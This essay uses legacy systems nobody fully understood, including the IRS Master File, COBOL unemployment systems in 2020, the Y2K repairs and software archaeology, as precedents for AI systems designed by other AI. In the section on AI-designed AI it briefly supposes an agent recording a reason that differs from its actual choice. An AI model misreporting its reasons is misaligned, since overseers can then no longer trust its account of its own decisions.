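# Legacy and automated systems that nobody understood, as precedents for AI designed by AI

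## What it means to depend on a system nobody understands

For decades, governments, banks, trading firms and cloud companies have run software and mathematical models that nobody on their staff could fully explain. This usually does no harm, since a program can pay pensions correctly even if nobody understands how it works. Understanding matters when the program has to handle an unusual case or somebody has to change it. Developers of artificial intelligence now face a similar situation, because AI systems have begun to do part of the work of building other AI systems, and the people in charge may not know why the resulting systems turned out as they did.

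On 28 August 2023, the flight-planning system of NATS, the company that runs British air traffic control, received a flight plan that contained both Devil's Lake, in North Dakota, and Deauville, in France, which share the code DVL. The main system and its backup both stopped. The local news site About Manchester reported that the failure affected over 700,000 passengers, 300,000 of them through cancellations, and that the on-call engineer took ninety minutes to reach headquarters. The regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, set up a panel, which produced the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure*. The panel recommended 34 changes, according to Computer Weekly's *Final report on Nats calls for improvements to contingency process*, and it wanted NATS to call in the supplier much sooner and to review its technical documentation. An explanation therefore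 existed, or at least somebody could work one out, but the people on duty did not have it.

A legacy system is software still in use after most of the people who built it have left and the technology around it has moved on, though definitions vary. *Agencies Need to Continue Addressing Critical Legacy Systems* (2023), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, defines such systems simply as "outdated or obsolete". *Legacy systems* (1995), by the computer scientist Keith Bennett, comes closer to the problem with an informal definition, "large software systems that we don't know how to cope with" and that the organisation cannot do without. Age matters less than whether anyone still understands the system, so a forty-year-old program whose maintainers know it well is less worrying than a two-year-old one whose programmers have all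 quit.

Opacity makes the difference. A system is opaque when the people responsible for it cannot explain or predict what it does in the cases that matter. Whether it is opaque depends on who is trying to understand it, because a supplier's engineers may fully understand a program that baffles its owner. It also depends on the case. NATS staff could presumably predict what their system would do with almost any flight plan, but not with the one that stopped it.

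Organisations get into this state in four ways. One is by losing knowledge they once had. The US nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA, closed the plant that made Fogbank, a classified warhead material, and years later found that it could no longer make it. GAO blamed poor record-keeping. In a reply posted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the agency said such difficulties were normal for any new production line, conceded that retirements had made them worse, and said the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. According to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*, one emergency effort failed, and finding a workable method took a further year and $69 million.

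Knowledge can also be divided, so that many people each know a part and nobody has the whole. When the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined how financial firms had changed their technology in 2019, it found that outside suppliers did 30% of the development work and that most firms did not track the suppliers' changes, as Pinsent Masons' *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers* relates. Or the knowledge is unchecked: someone could have looked and nobody did. For GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025), auditors asked about a 30-year-old system at the Department of Commerce. Officials answered that three bureaus each managed their own hardware for it, and that the Census Bureau's was unknown. (There is some divided knowledge in that answer too. Real cases are seldom pure.)

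Last, the knowledge may be missing because no one ever had it, in which case tracking down a retired engineer won't recover it. For example, foam broke off the Space Shuttle's external tank during launches. According to *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011), engineers had known about the problem for two decades and repeatedly tried to fix it, but still did not fully understand it.

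### Why keeping the code and the manuals may not be enough

In *Programming as Theory Building*, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argued that an organisation could keep all of a program's source code, manuals and design notes and still lack the programmers' understanding of it. He considered that understanding the main product of programming, and the code and documents secondary. He called it a theory, in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In this sense, a person who has a theory of an activity can do it and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

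A programmer who has the theory of a program knows which piece of the world each part of it corresponds to, and can explain why each part is the way it is. When asked for a change, the programmer can see how the new demand resembles something the program already does, and therefore where the change belongs. Much of Naur's argument rests on this ability to see resemblances. He thought no set of rules could capture it, just as none can capture how people recognise a face or a tune, so a manual can't convey it either.

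His best evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates what programmers write into instructions a machine can run. Group A had built a good one. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer, and contracted with group A for the annotated code, plenty of written design discussion, and personal advice. Group B was highly motivated, but in several major cases it proposed patches that would have wrecked the design. The patches ignored what the compiler's structure could already do, although the documentation discussed those facilities at length. Group A's members spotted this instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure, and group B got the compiler it wanted.

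Other programmers in group B's organisation then took over the compiler, this time without group A to consult. About ten years later, a member of group A learned that the compiler's original structure was still visible, but that shapeless additions had made it entirely ineffective.

Naur said that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. A dead program can keep running and producing useful results, and people see that it is dead only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. This nearly describes a legacy system. Naur also held that reviving a program from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible", though he added that entirely dead programs are rare, since somebody usually remembers something. Still, he thought a new team would generally do better to discard the old program text and solve the problem afresh.

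The argument has force, but the evidence for it is thin. Naur offers the compiler and one other case, a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories. The system's own fault-finders easily solved problems that customers' programmers could not solve with full documentation. Both cases come from his experience or from people he knew, and neither includes a comparison. They show that capable readers can fail even with good documentation, but they cannot show that no documentation would have worked.

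Two recent papers address this point for coding agents, which are AI systems that write and modify software with some independence. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) starts from Naur's view, on which a language model cannot learn a program's theory and the human programmer must carry it, but argues that well-written prose can convey that theory. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) directly opposes Naur. It argues that because coding agents retain nothing between sessions, the theory has to be kept outside them, mainly in the code, where anyone can inspect, run and verify it.

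This last argument moves rather quickly from what agents need to what code can supply. If Naur is right, the need goes unmet, and each new session puts an agent in the same position as the compiler's later maintainers, with the text but nobody to ask. However, an agent can reread all the documentation every time it starts work, which few human maintainers do, and Naur's two cases don't include such readers.

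### Complexity and coupling

Naur's subject is what people know. The sociologist Charles Perrow supplied two terms for the systems themselves.

A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that are hard to see. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow gives the example of a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one part of the process to warm another, so that a fault can surface far from its cause. An assembly line has little interactive complexity, because a breakdown in the middle does not interact in surprising ways with one near the end.

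Tight coupling means that steps follow each other quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack to stop or recover. A dam is tightly coupled although it is simple. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision.

Perrow lists limited understanding as a feature of complex systems, so complexity and opacity often go together. But a simple payroll program also becomes opaque once everyone who understood it has left. Perrow and his critics disagree about whether complexity and tight coupling together make accidents inevitable.

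### AI that other AI systems design

AI-designed AI is an AI system for which other AI systems wrote or chose most of the code, the training data, the training method or the tests. The AI development pipeline runs from a research idea through data, training and testing to a released model. A laboratory can hand some of these steps to AI and keep others, so whether a system is AI-designed is a matter of degree. The code, the trained weights and the reasons for research decisions can all be opaque.

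The code is ordinary software that gathers data, runs the training and scores the tests, and a competent person can read it. The danger is mostly unchecked knowledge, when agents write more code than anyone has time to read. Naur's view suggests a further difficulty, because a human team takes years to disperse, whereas an agent without memory is gone when its session ends. Any theory it had of the program (if "theory" is the right word) is then lost unless a person has learned it or a document records it, so the program could be dead, in Naur's sense, on the day it first runs.

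Weights are the numbers inside a trained model that fix its behaviour. No person writes them, and nobody decides what a particular number is for. A training program adjusts them a little at a time, over a vast number of examples, until the model's outputs score well. Here the knowledge is absent, as it was with the Shuttle's foam. This is just as true of a model whose training people designed by hand, so AIs that design models inherit this kind of opacity.

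The reasons for research decisions are easier to overlook. For example, an agent running experiments might remove a class of documents from the training data because a small trial model scored better without them. If the released model handled contracts badly a year later, engineers could find the line of code that filtered out the documents, but not the reason for it. The reason may be in one of several thousand logs that nobody opened, or the agent may have recorded a reason that had little to do with its actual choice. Human researchers also forget their reasons or make them sound neater afterwards, but colleagues can usually ask them about their decisions.

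Older systems, such as a bank's half-forgotten payment program, are clearly a precedent for the code of an AI designed by AI. They are much less clearly a precedent for its weights, and the reasons for research decisions fall somewhere in between.

### What failures can and cannot teach

The older cases are a biased sample, because regulators and inquiries write long reports about systems that broke, and nobody commissions one about an opaque system that ran without trouble. These cases therefore cannot show how often opaque systems fail.

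Political scientist Barbara Geddes's *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990) shows how badly it can mislead to study only cases with the same outcome. Scholars who wanted to explain rapid economic growth had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which had all grown fast. All five governments kept organised labour under control, so many of these scholars concluded that repressing labour helps growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with their growth between 1960 and 1982. Among East Asian countries alone the theory fit well, with differences in repression accounting statistically for 56% of the differences in growth (an r-squared of 0.56). Across the wider set, which included many countries that had repressed labour and grown slowly, the r-squared fell to 0.07 and the slope was slightly negative.

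The same difficulty arises when the outcome is failure rather than growth and the suspected cause is opacity rather than repression. Regulation Tomorrow notes that over 90% of the firms in the FCA's survey relied on legacy technology in some form. An investigator who visits only banks that suffered a disaster will therefore find old technology at nearly all of them, but would find much the same at banks that had no disaster. Perrow complains that accident investigators in general blame whatever conditions they find at the wrecked plant, and that no one examines the plants that had the same conditions and no accident.

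A single well-documented failure can show that a certain chain of events is possible, how long people took to find the cause, and what the repair cost. Estimating a failure rate requires counting successes too, and the FCA came closer to that than most. It analysed over a million technology changes that firms made in 2019. Pinsent Masons reports that 1.6% of the changes caused an incident, rising to 3.8% for major changes, and Regulation Tomorrow adds that firms with a lower proportion of legacy technology had a higher success rate. This is decent evidence that old systems are harder to change safely. But the amount of legacy technology a firm has is only a rough proxy for how poorly its staff understand its systems, and a count of changes leaves out the old systems that firms didn't change that year.

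## Decades-old government code: taxes, pensions and unemployment pay

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps its accounts of individual taxpayers in the Individual Master File, a system from the 1960s that is still in use. Programs of that generation mostly work in batches. The computer stores every account in one long file, ordered by account number. Returns, payments and corrections accumulate for a day or a week, and a sorting program then puts them in the same order. The main program goes through both lists together, usually overnight, updating each account as it reaches it. This method suited magnetic tape, which a machine has to read from one end to the other. A large agency performs many of these passes, called runs, in sequence, each using the previous run's output.

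*The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA), uses the terms posting, settlement and analysis for the work of the most complex programs in the Master File. Roughly, these programs enter each transaction on the right account, calculate what the taxpayer owes or is owed, and determine what should happen next.

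IRS programmers wrote these programs in assembly language, in which each line corresponds to about one processor instruction. A reader sees numbers moving between storage locations and has to work out that they represent, say, a late-payment penalty. Many benefit systems instead use COBOL, a much more readable language that a committee of manufacturers and government users began designing in 1959 for business work. In *Built to Last* (2020), the historian Mar Hicks gives the example "MULTIPLY EARNINGS BY TAXRATE GIVING SOCIAL-SECUR ROUNDED" and quotes Jean Sammet, the language's main architect, as expecting managers to be able to read it.

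Even readable code gets harder to understand as legislatures change the rules. Suppose a state grants widowed farmers an extra allowance in 1979, and a programmer marks them with a spare digit in each record. The allowance ends in 1986, but by then someone else has used the same digit to hold back certain refunds for checking. Anyone who removes the digit forty years later will release those refunds unchecked. They could not have learned about the rule from a statute or manual, because it exists only in the code. Wisconsin's unemployment system had grown to about 8.6 million lines by 2020, after fifty years of updates.

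According to the IRS's *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan*, new staff increasingly don't know the old languages and data structures, and the employees who do are eligible to retire. The plan also lists "logic extraction" as work still to do. This means reading the code of the old runs to find out which rules it applies. Programmers have techniques for this, but an agency needs them only if it has no other reliable statement of the rules.

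### Replacing the Individual Master File

The IRS has been trying to replace the Master File for over twenty years. Its Customer Account Data Engine (CADE) was meant to replace the file completely, and the agency delivered part of CADE in August 2004. According to the National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems*, the IRS gave up on CADE in 2009 and chartered CADE 2 the same year.

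GAO found in 2021 that the IRS had revised CADE 2's cost, schedule and scope goals seven times between 2016 and 2019 alone. One major milestone slipped from 2014 to 2023, and the IRS narrowed its aim from replacing the entire Master File to replacing its core functions. By September 2022 it had suspended work on CADE 2 and on retiring the Master File, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). The work later resumed, and the IRS made rewriting the old code one of the key projects in its plan for spending its money from the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022.

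The part that got furthest, begun in April 2016, was a project to rewrite the two posting, settlement and analysis programs in Java, a modern language. Testers ran the same data through the old assembly code and the new Java code and compared the results. They sorted the mismatches into coding errors in the Java, logic or data problems in the old system, and "acceptable differences", which they left alone after checking that the differences did no harm downstream.

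In effect, the Java code's output counted as correct if it matched the old program's. This is sensible if the aim is to avoid surprising about 163 million taxpayers. But a match shows only that the Java does what the assembly code did on the data tested, not that anybody knows why the assembly code did it.

The IRS had planned to run the two systems side by side only after the new one had completed 38 processing cycles without a defect. By September 2023 the team knew it would not reach that goal by April 2024, when the parallel run was due to start. In November the chief information officer verbally approved starting on time anyway and fixing as many defects as possible along the way. According to a briefing that month, the new programs would now not go through a peak filing season until after they had gone live, and staff would have to keep the old system ready as a fallback.

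In December the IRS marked the risk of a late start as closed. TIGTA objected that the defects remained and that Congress would no longer see the problem in the quarterly reports on IRS technology. The project's managers replied that they had closed the risk because a plan to deal with it was under way, but the IRS agreed to report it in future. The agency eventually put off the switch until after the 2025 filing season (Government Executive, *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million*, 2024). The IRS itself estimated that a six-month delay could cost up to $70 million.

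The two Java programs have run in production since mid-2025, nine years after the project began. The IRS has also converted several of the runs that prepare transactions for posting, and used AI tools to improve the new code's performance. In spring 2026 it still had to translate other runs from assembly and had not started on those that finalise accounts. It expected to spend $316 million in fiscal year 2026 on tax account management, which includes the Master File and several related systems. In 2021 the agency planned to retire the Master File by 2030. A former acting commissioner has since said the IRS expects to finish modernising its systems by 2028, according to The Tax Adviser. There is some reason to doubt both dates, given the record.

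It's hard to tell how much of this delay comes from opacity. Changing the goals seven times in four years would slow a replacement project even if everyone understood the old software. IRS staff also still add each year's tax changes to the old code, so the Master File is not dead in Naur's sense, though apparently too few people know it to replace it quickly.

### Other federal systems, and Social Security

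For its 2025 review of old federal systems, GAO asked each of 24 agencies to name the three that most needed replacing. It scored the 69 systems they named on 16 attributes, including age, running costs and security risk. The 11 with the worst scores were between 23 and 60 years old. Eight of them used outdated programming languages, four had unsupported hardware or software, and seven had known security weaknesses.

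Only three of the 11 systems had complete modernisation plans, which GAO defined as having milestones, a description of the work and a decision about what to do with the old system. Six had partial plans. The Defense and Energy systems had none, although the Defense system was the oldest of the 11. Agencies had nevertheless begun replacing seven of the eight systems that lacked a complete plan. The National Taxpayers Union notes that, for one of the two Treasury systems, GAO reported that planning, prototypes and investigation alone would cost $72 million.

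GAO's 2019 list of ten legacy systems is more useful for judging progress because GAO followed up on it. By February 2025, agencies had finished replacing three of them. GAO has asked Congress to consider requiring proper replacement plans, but Congress had not acted by February 2026.

The Social Security Administration, which pays federal pensions and disability benefits, had roughly 60 million lines of COBOL in production in 2014, according to an agency report quoted in Increment's *It's COBOL all the way down*. In March 2025 WIRED reported that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, was assembling people to move the agency off COBOL within months. The story described only a plan, so it doesn't show that any code was moved.

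The schedule was extremely ambitious. The IRS spent nine years on two programs. Commonwealth Bank of Australia spent five years, starting in 2012, and a reported $750 million moving its core software off a COBOL mainframe. Much of the IRS's difficulty came after the code had been translated into Java, when testers had to get its outputs to match those of the old code. Faster translation would not have removed that difficulty.

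### Unemployment pay in spring 2020

State unemployment systems had mostly paid people on time until March 2020. Then the pandemic hit, and in every remaining week of the year people filed more new claims than in any week before the pandemic since records began in 1967. Websites crashed and phone lines jammed. Congress also changed the rules, adding $600 a week to everyone's benefit, extending payments by 13 weeks and covering self-employed and gig workers, whom the state programs had never covered.

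In early April New Jersey's governor, Phil Murphy, appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL. "Literally, we have systems that are 40-plus-years-old," he said, as quoted in Communications of the ACM's *COBOL Programmers are Back In Demand. Seriously*. In June, Wisconsin was still processing claims from March. It rejected over 250,000 claims that year, compared with 50,000 to 100,000 in earlier years. A person had to handle each rejection, so the unit responsible grew from 16 staff to 140.

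Did the old software make any difference, or would any system have buckled? Navarrete (2026), in *COBOLing Together UI Benefits*, set out to measure this. Navarrete, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, established from officials, news articles and other records that 28 states still used COBOL for unemployment pay in 2020 and 22 did not. The study then compares credit and debit card spending in the two groups, using daily data that cover about a tenth of US card spending. In simplified form, the main equation is:

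$$Y_{it} = \beta\,(\text{COBOL}_i \times \text{Post}_t) + \delta\,(\text{Rep}_i \times \text{Post}_t) + \psi_i + \phi_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here *Y* is spending in state *i* on day *t*, relative to January 2020 and seasonally adjusted. *Post* is 1 from 13 March 2020, when the federal government declared an emergency, and 0 before it. The term ψ absorbs lasting differences between states, φ absorbs nationwide changes on each day, and ε is the error. The coefficient β is the extra change in spending in COBOL states after the emergency began. *Rep* is the Republican share of the 2016 presidential vote. Navarrete included it because COBOL states leaned Democratic and their residents were more cautious about the virus, so they might have spent less even if every benefit had arrived on time.

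Without the political term, spending fell 4.1 percentage points more in COBOL states. Adding the term reduced the difference to 2.8 points, and it stayed between 2.4 and 2.8 when Navarrete added infection and death rates, poverty, education and other controls. The share of first payments that took more than 70 days also rose 2.1 percentage points more in COBOL states.

The vote share captures caution only roughly, so some of the remaining 2.8 points may still be caution. The results by income are some evidence against this. The effect is clearest in the middle two quarters of the income range and statistically indistinguishable from zero in the richest quarter, whose members were the least likely to need unemployment pay. The poorest quarter shows no strong effect either, which weakens this evidence, though the estimates there are noisy. Separately, Gelman, Orlando and Patki found in *The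 Impact of Government Transfer Payment Frequency on Consumption* that people waiting for unemployment pay reduced their spending by about half the income they had lost.

Navarrete converted the 2.8 points into dollars by applying them to the COBOL states' spending, from April to July 2020, on the kinds of things people buy by card. This came to $40 billion, or about 0.3% of those states' GDP. *DON'T INHALE* (Larson, 2026), a WIRED column that compares COBOL to asbestos, gives $105 billion for 2020. Extending Navarrete's rate from mid-March to the end of December would give nearly $100 billion, which is close to Larson's figure.

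Navarrete estimates that modernising all 28 systems would have cost less than $500 million, based on a Wisconsin contract worth up to $16.5 million. The estimate assumes that Wisconsin stays within budget and that other states pay about the same, but the IRS's experience gives little reason to assume either.

### Is COBOL to blame?

Hicks thinks the states were wrong to blame COBOL. In New Jersey, the website where people filed claims, which was written in Java, caused the breakdowns, while the COBOL program behind it kept processing claims. Hicks cites later investigations for this without describing them, but other sources support parts of this account. According to Ad Hoc's *The problem might not be COBOL* (2020), New Jersey never hired any COBOL programmers because the real problem was online forms that could not handle the demand. Ad Hoc builds online services for governments, so it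 has an interest in that diagnosis. But New Jersey's labour department had warned in 2003 that its "archaic" unemployment website could fail if claims surged, according to Built In's *What New Jersey's COBOL Disaster Teaches Us*.

Hicks also argues that state governments had laid off COBOL programmers to save money, and that the programmers had not simply grown old and retired. Hicks says plenty of younger ones were available, citing a COBOL programmers' Facebook group where most members were between 25 and 35. A Facebook group is weak evidence, and Navarrete reports that some states were short of COBOL programmers even after retired ones came back. Even an excellent young COBOL programmer would need a long time to learn why Wisconsin's 8.6 million lines of code are written the way they are.

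Navarrete's results contradict Hicks less than they first appear to. The study uses COBOL as a marker for an unmodernised benefit system, which may also have a poor website or no mobile version. New Jersey counts as a COBOL state even if its Java website caused all the problems. Navarrete accepts that COBOL may not explain the whole difference. Before the pandemic, COBOL states had a smaller share of very late payments than the others, as Hicks would predict.

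The data on delays are harder for Hicks to explain. The 70 days start when a claimant has successfully filed, so they exclude time lost to a crashed website. Processing after that point was slower in the COBOL states. The cause may have been the code or a shortage of people to deal with rejected claims, as in Wisconsin, and Navarrete's controls do not include staffing. Hicks could fairly reply that the argument was always about thin staffing. States with modern software also had long delays. In both groups of states, more than 15% of first payments took over 70 days in every month from July to December 2020. The difference of 2.1 percentage points between the groups is modest by comparison.

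The case against the old systems is stronger on changing the rules than on handling the volume of claims. Navarrete, citing Wendell Primus, an adviser to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, reports that many drafters of the 2020 relief law would have preferred to replace a larger share of each worker's lost wages. They knew that reprogramming the state systems to do this would delay the money for a long time. So Congress added the same $600 a week for everyone, and the median recipient got more from unemployment pay than from their old job.

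## Recovering lost knowledge: the year 2000 repairs and reverse engineering since

Many old programs stored years as two digits, so that 65 meant 1965, and would have treated the year 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies all over the world had to change this code by a fixed date. They knew the date in advance, whereas the states had almost no warning of the surge in unemployment claims in 2020. The year 2000 repairs were the largest known effort to re-read software whose authors had left.

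In 1999, a program could find the age of someone born in 1965 by subtracting 65 from 99, which gives 34. A year later, it would subtract 65 from 00 and get −65. A COBOL program that stored the answer in a field with no room for a minus sign would record 65, making a 35-year-old appear old enough for a pension. The error could go unnoticed because the program would not crash.

Storing years as two digits made sense at first because memory was expensive. Core memory on an IBM computer of the early 1960s cost about $1 per byte, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. The computer scientist Peter Neumann recalls in *Y2K Redux* (2020) that he and his colleagues on Multics, an early operating system, recognised the problem in COBOL in 1965. But most programmers assumed that someone would replace their programs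 long before the problem mattered. Alan Greenspan, who wrote such programs before he ran the Federal Reserve, reportedly told Congress in 1998 that they were badly documented and that he would struggle to follow his own.

The two-digit year was a latent defect, a fault that does no harm in a running system until unusual conditions trigger it. It could also cause common-mode failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once because they share a weakness. For example, a backup computer does not help if it stores years with two digits, as the main one does.

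### Finding the dates and fixing them

Organisations first had to find out what software they were running. Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who led Deloitte's year 2000 consulting work, describes a meeting with 60 IT directors from one large British group in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017). None of them was confident of being able to rebuild their key systems without introducing errors. Programmers had typically corrected and extended the software using copies in their own directories, written nothing down, and then left, so the group's source code did not necessarily match the programs it was running.

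There were two main repairs. Expanding every year to four digits removed the ambiguity for good, but it meant converting the stored data as well as the programs, and doing so in step with every other system that exchanged dates with them. Windowing left the data alone. The program guessed the century instead, for instance by reading 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Someone born in 65 then has an age of 2000 − 1965 = 35, as they should. But if one company's window ended at 19 and its supplier's at 29, they would disagree by a century about a date in 25. And no window can tell a child of 4 from a woman of 104. (In 1992, Mary Bandar of Winona, Minnesota, who was born in "88", got an invitation to join an infant class.)

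Consultants expected the price of repairs to rise from $1 or $2 per line of code in 1996 to over $4 by 1998, as programmers became scarce. Thomas says it fell to a few pennies because automated tools became very good at finding and fixing dates. This is encouraging, but the task was unusually easy. The tools looked for one known kind of fault, and a programmer could repair the date handling in a payroll program without learning why it calculated pay the way it did.

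Estimates of the total cost of the year 2000 repairs are rough. The Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), gives about $100 billion for the United States, and Thomas gives $300 billion to $500 billion for the world but warns that the evidence is poor. Companies had trouble predicting even their own costs. AT&T, for example, raised its estimate from $300 million to $900 million, according to the Senate committee's earlier report.

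Windowing repairs also expire, and nobody knows how many have yet to do so. O'Gara (2020) cites an estimate from New Scientist that 80% of the computers repaired in 1999 used windowing, often with 2020 as the limit. Slashdot's *This Year's Y2K20 Bug Came Directly From 'A Lazy Fix'* (2020) reports that some cash registers, parking meters and a wrestling video game, WWE 2K20, failed in January 2020. The game is too new to have been repaired in 1999, though it may have inherited old code or an old habit. New York's parking meters stopped taking cards because the manufacturer had not changed an end date in the payment software, and Sophos' *Is the Y2K bug alive after all?* (2020) casts doubt on whether the two-digit year was involved.

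### Was the effort necessary?

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The Senate committee concluded that the spending had been necessary, and Thomas agrees. The economist John Quiggin had argued in the Australian press beforehand that the danger was exaggerated, and he maintains in *The Y2K scare* (2004) that most of the money was wasted.

Quiggin's best evidence is that countries and firms that did little to prepare had few problems. Italy's official year 2000 body first met in February 1999, and many small American businesses made no preparations. Most of them seem to have managed by "fix on failure", waiting for something to break and then repairing it. Quiggin thinks this would have suited all but a few critical systems. He attributes the overspending to managers' incentives. A manager who argued for waiting would get little credit for the savings and all the blame for a breakdown,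 perhaps in court, while a manager who spent too much could say that the spending had worked.

If Quiggin is right about the incentives, company boards would have approved the spending whether or not it was needed. That would also answer an argument by Stephen Horn, the congressman who led the House's oversight. Horn said that boards would never have allowed such spending unless it was needed, as Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) reports.

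The comparison between countries is weaker than it looks, though. Italy still spent about $2.5 billion, according to International Data Corporation estimates quoted by Thomas, or $97 for each telephone line against $195 in the United States. Latecomers could also use tools that others had paid to develop and software that suppliers had already corrected. The Senate committee adds that multinational companies repaired their own sites abroad, and that many organisations set their computers' clocks back, which postponed the problem. Quiggin replies that if it was so easy to benefit from other people's work, Australia should have waited too. That is a fair point about Australia, but it doesn't show that everybody could have waited.

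Tests before 2000 found serious faults. Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missile would not have fired, and when a Swedish nuclear operator set its reactor's computers forward to 1 January 2000, the computers shut the reactor down. But testing in late 1999 suggested that only 0.001% of embedded chips (small processors inside lifts, pumps and other equipment) would fail, against earlier forecasts of 2% to 3%. Much of the money spent checking equipment was therefore probably wasted. The repairs also did some harm. A faulty one cut off the Pentagon's satellite intelligence for two and a half hours.

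Fix on failure works only if somebody notices the failure. In January 2000, a computer that estimated the risk of Down's syndrome in pregnancy at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield began to miscalculate mothers' ages. The error went on for over four months and gave 150 women wrong results. Four of them gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome after the hospital had told them their risk was low, and two others had late abortions, according to The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*. Staff thought the results looked odd, but put it down to "a different mixture of women coming through".

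Quiggin could class this laboratory program as one of the critical systems that deserved repair. But someone has to know in advance which systems are critical, and a program that had worked for ten years may not have looked like one. The repairs to large record-keeping systems seem justified, but much of the other repair work does not. Nobody can say how much, because the governments that ran these repair programmes never properly evaluated them.

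### How software archaeology works

Programmers sometimes call working out what old software does, and why, "software archaeology". It usually starts with an inventory and ends with replacing the system one piece at a time. Suppose, for example, that a pension fund pays each member one-twelfth of an annual pension every month, and its rules don't cover fractions of a penny.

Staff first take an inventory, going through job schedules, access logs and network connections to list which programs run and which files they exchange. Here they find the payment program and a ledger program that reads its output. They could easily miss a job that runs only in April, or a spreadsheet on somebody's desktop that also reads that output. They also can't learn from the inventory whether anyone still needs the output.

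Next they read the code, using a tool that lists every line that uses or changes a particular figure. The year 2000 scanners did this for dates. At the pension fund, the tool leads to a line that rounds each monthly payment to the nearest penny, and then to another that rounds it up for anyone who joined before April 1974. An early joiner with an annual pension of £10,000 therefore gets £833.34 a month instead of £833.33. No document mentions this rule, and reading the code doesn't show whether it still applies to anyone or why somebody wrote it. This method also requires the right source code, which those 60 directors could not count on having.

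Engineers can recover part of the missing knowledge by tracing, which means recording which lines of a program run on real data, and with what values. They might find that 212 payments went through the rounding-up line in March. If the line had not run at all, it might be obsolete, or needed only for a case that comes up once a year. Engineers can create some rare cases deliberately. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at one of its assembly plants forward to 31 December 1999, and the security system would not let anybody in or out.

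The fourth step is to write characterisation tests, which record what the program does now. An engineer runs the program on chosen cases and saves the results as the expected answers, such as £833.34 for a member who joined on 31 March 1974 and £833.33 for one who joined the next day. If a later change alters either payment, a test fails. The tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and they preserve the program's mistakes along with its rules.

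In a parallel run, the old and new programs both process the same live data, and staff compare the results. This catches cases that nobody thought to test. If the new program rounds every payment to the nearest penny, 212 differences appear in the first month. But a parallel run can't test how the new program handles events that don't occur during it, and staff have to investigate every mismatch, as the IRS's testers did. Usually only the old program's payments go out, so nobody learns how banks, ledgers and pensioners will react to the new one's.

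They find that out when they start replacing the old system piece by piece. The fund might move a few hundred members to the new program and keep the old one ready in case it has to switch back. If the ledger program has its own copy of the rounding rule and rejects payments that are a penny short, the fund will discover it then, and only those members will be affected. But the old and new programs have to share data until the replacement is finished, which can take years, and an organisation that starts with the easy pieces may never get to the hard ones.

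### When the old program is the only specification

The fund still doesn't know whether the extra penny is a rule or a mistake. It may have promised its existing members in 1974 that none of them would ever get less than a full twelfth, or a programmer may have picked the wrong rounding routine and nobody noticed. The code would be identical in both cases. Because the ledger now depends on the extra penny, removing it would cause trouble even if it began as a mistake.

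More testing can't settle which it was, so the fund needs other evidence, such as the minutes of a meeting, an old letter to members or a retired clerk's memory. If nothing survives, someone with authority has to decide what the rule will be from now on. That may be sensible, but it doesn't recover the lost knowledge. The same problem arises, with far more than a penny at stake, when a line of code decides who gets a pension at all.

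The year 2000 teams mostly escaped this difficulty, because they had a standard outside the program. Everyone agreed on what year it was.

### What language models can recover

Language models now do some of this reading and translating. In *SEDCoT*, Entin, Gu and colleagues (2026) had four models translate 319 COBOL programs into C, a more widely used language, and compared each translation's output with the original program's on 500 inputs. Without feedback, the models matched the original on 29% to 39% of the tests, depending on the model. Entin and colleagues then generated more tests, partly with a tool that works out which inputs will send a program down each of its paths. They showed the models the failures and asked for repairs. When a failure was especially hard to fix, they cut the input down to the shortest version that still failed. The repairs raised the scores to between 58%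 and 72%, but no translation matched on every input.

These figures are a poor guide to what the best models can do today, because all four models were small or dated from 2024 and early 2025. The test programs were also tiny, with a median of 32 lines, which made the task easier than real work. But many of the inputs made it harder, because they contained scrambled or unprintable characters that a real payroll file might never contain.

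An example in *SEDCoT* shows the pension fund's problem on a small scale. A COBOL program reads two pieces of text and prints "foo" if they are the same. If the user types nothing, it still prints "foo", because the compiler gives both empty variables the same starting value. *SEDCoT* counts a translation as wrong if it prints nothing in this case. It is unknown whether the programmer intended this behavior, and the score doesn't depend on it.

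Conventional software can translate COBOL into C by fixed rules. Entin and colleagues used one such tool, GnuCOBOL, as their standard of correctness. But it turned one short program into 283 lines of C, plus two supporting files, where a person would have needed about 20 lines. An organisation that used GnuCOBOL this way would preserve its old program's behaviour but understand the program no better.

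Specialised training helps with some tasks. Dau, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *COBOL-Coder*, trained a model on COBOL and found that it translated 84% of short problems from COBOL to Java correctly at the first attempt, but only 35% from Java to COBOL. COBOL to Java is the direction that matters for replacing old systems. But both results come from textbook-style exercises, which are unlike a benefits program that has been amended for fifty years.

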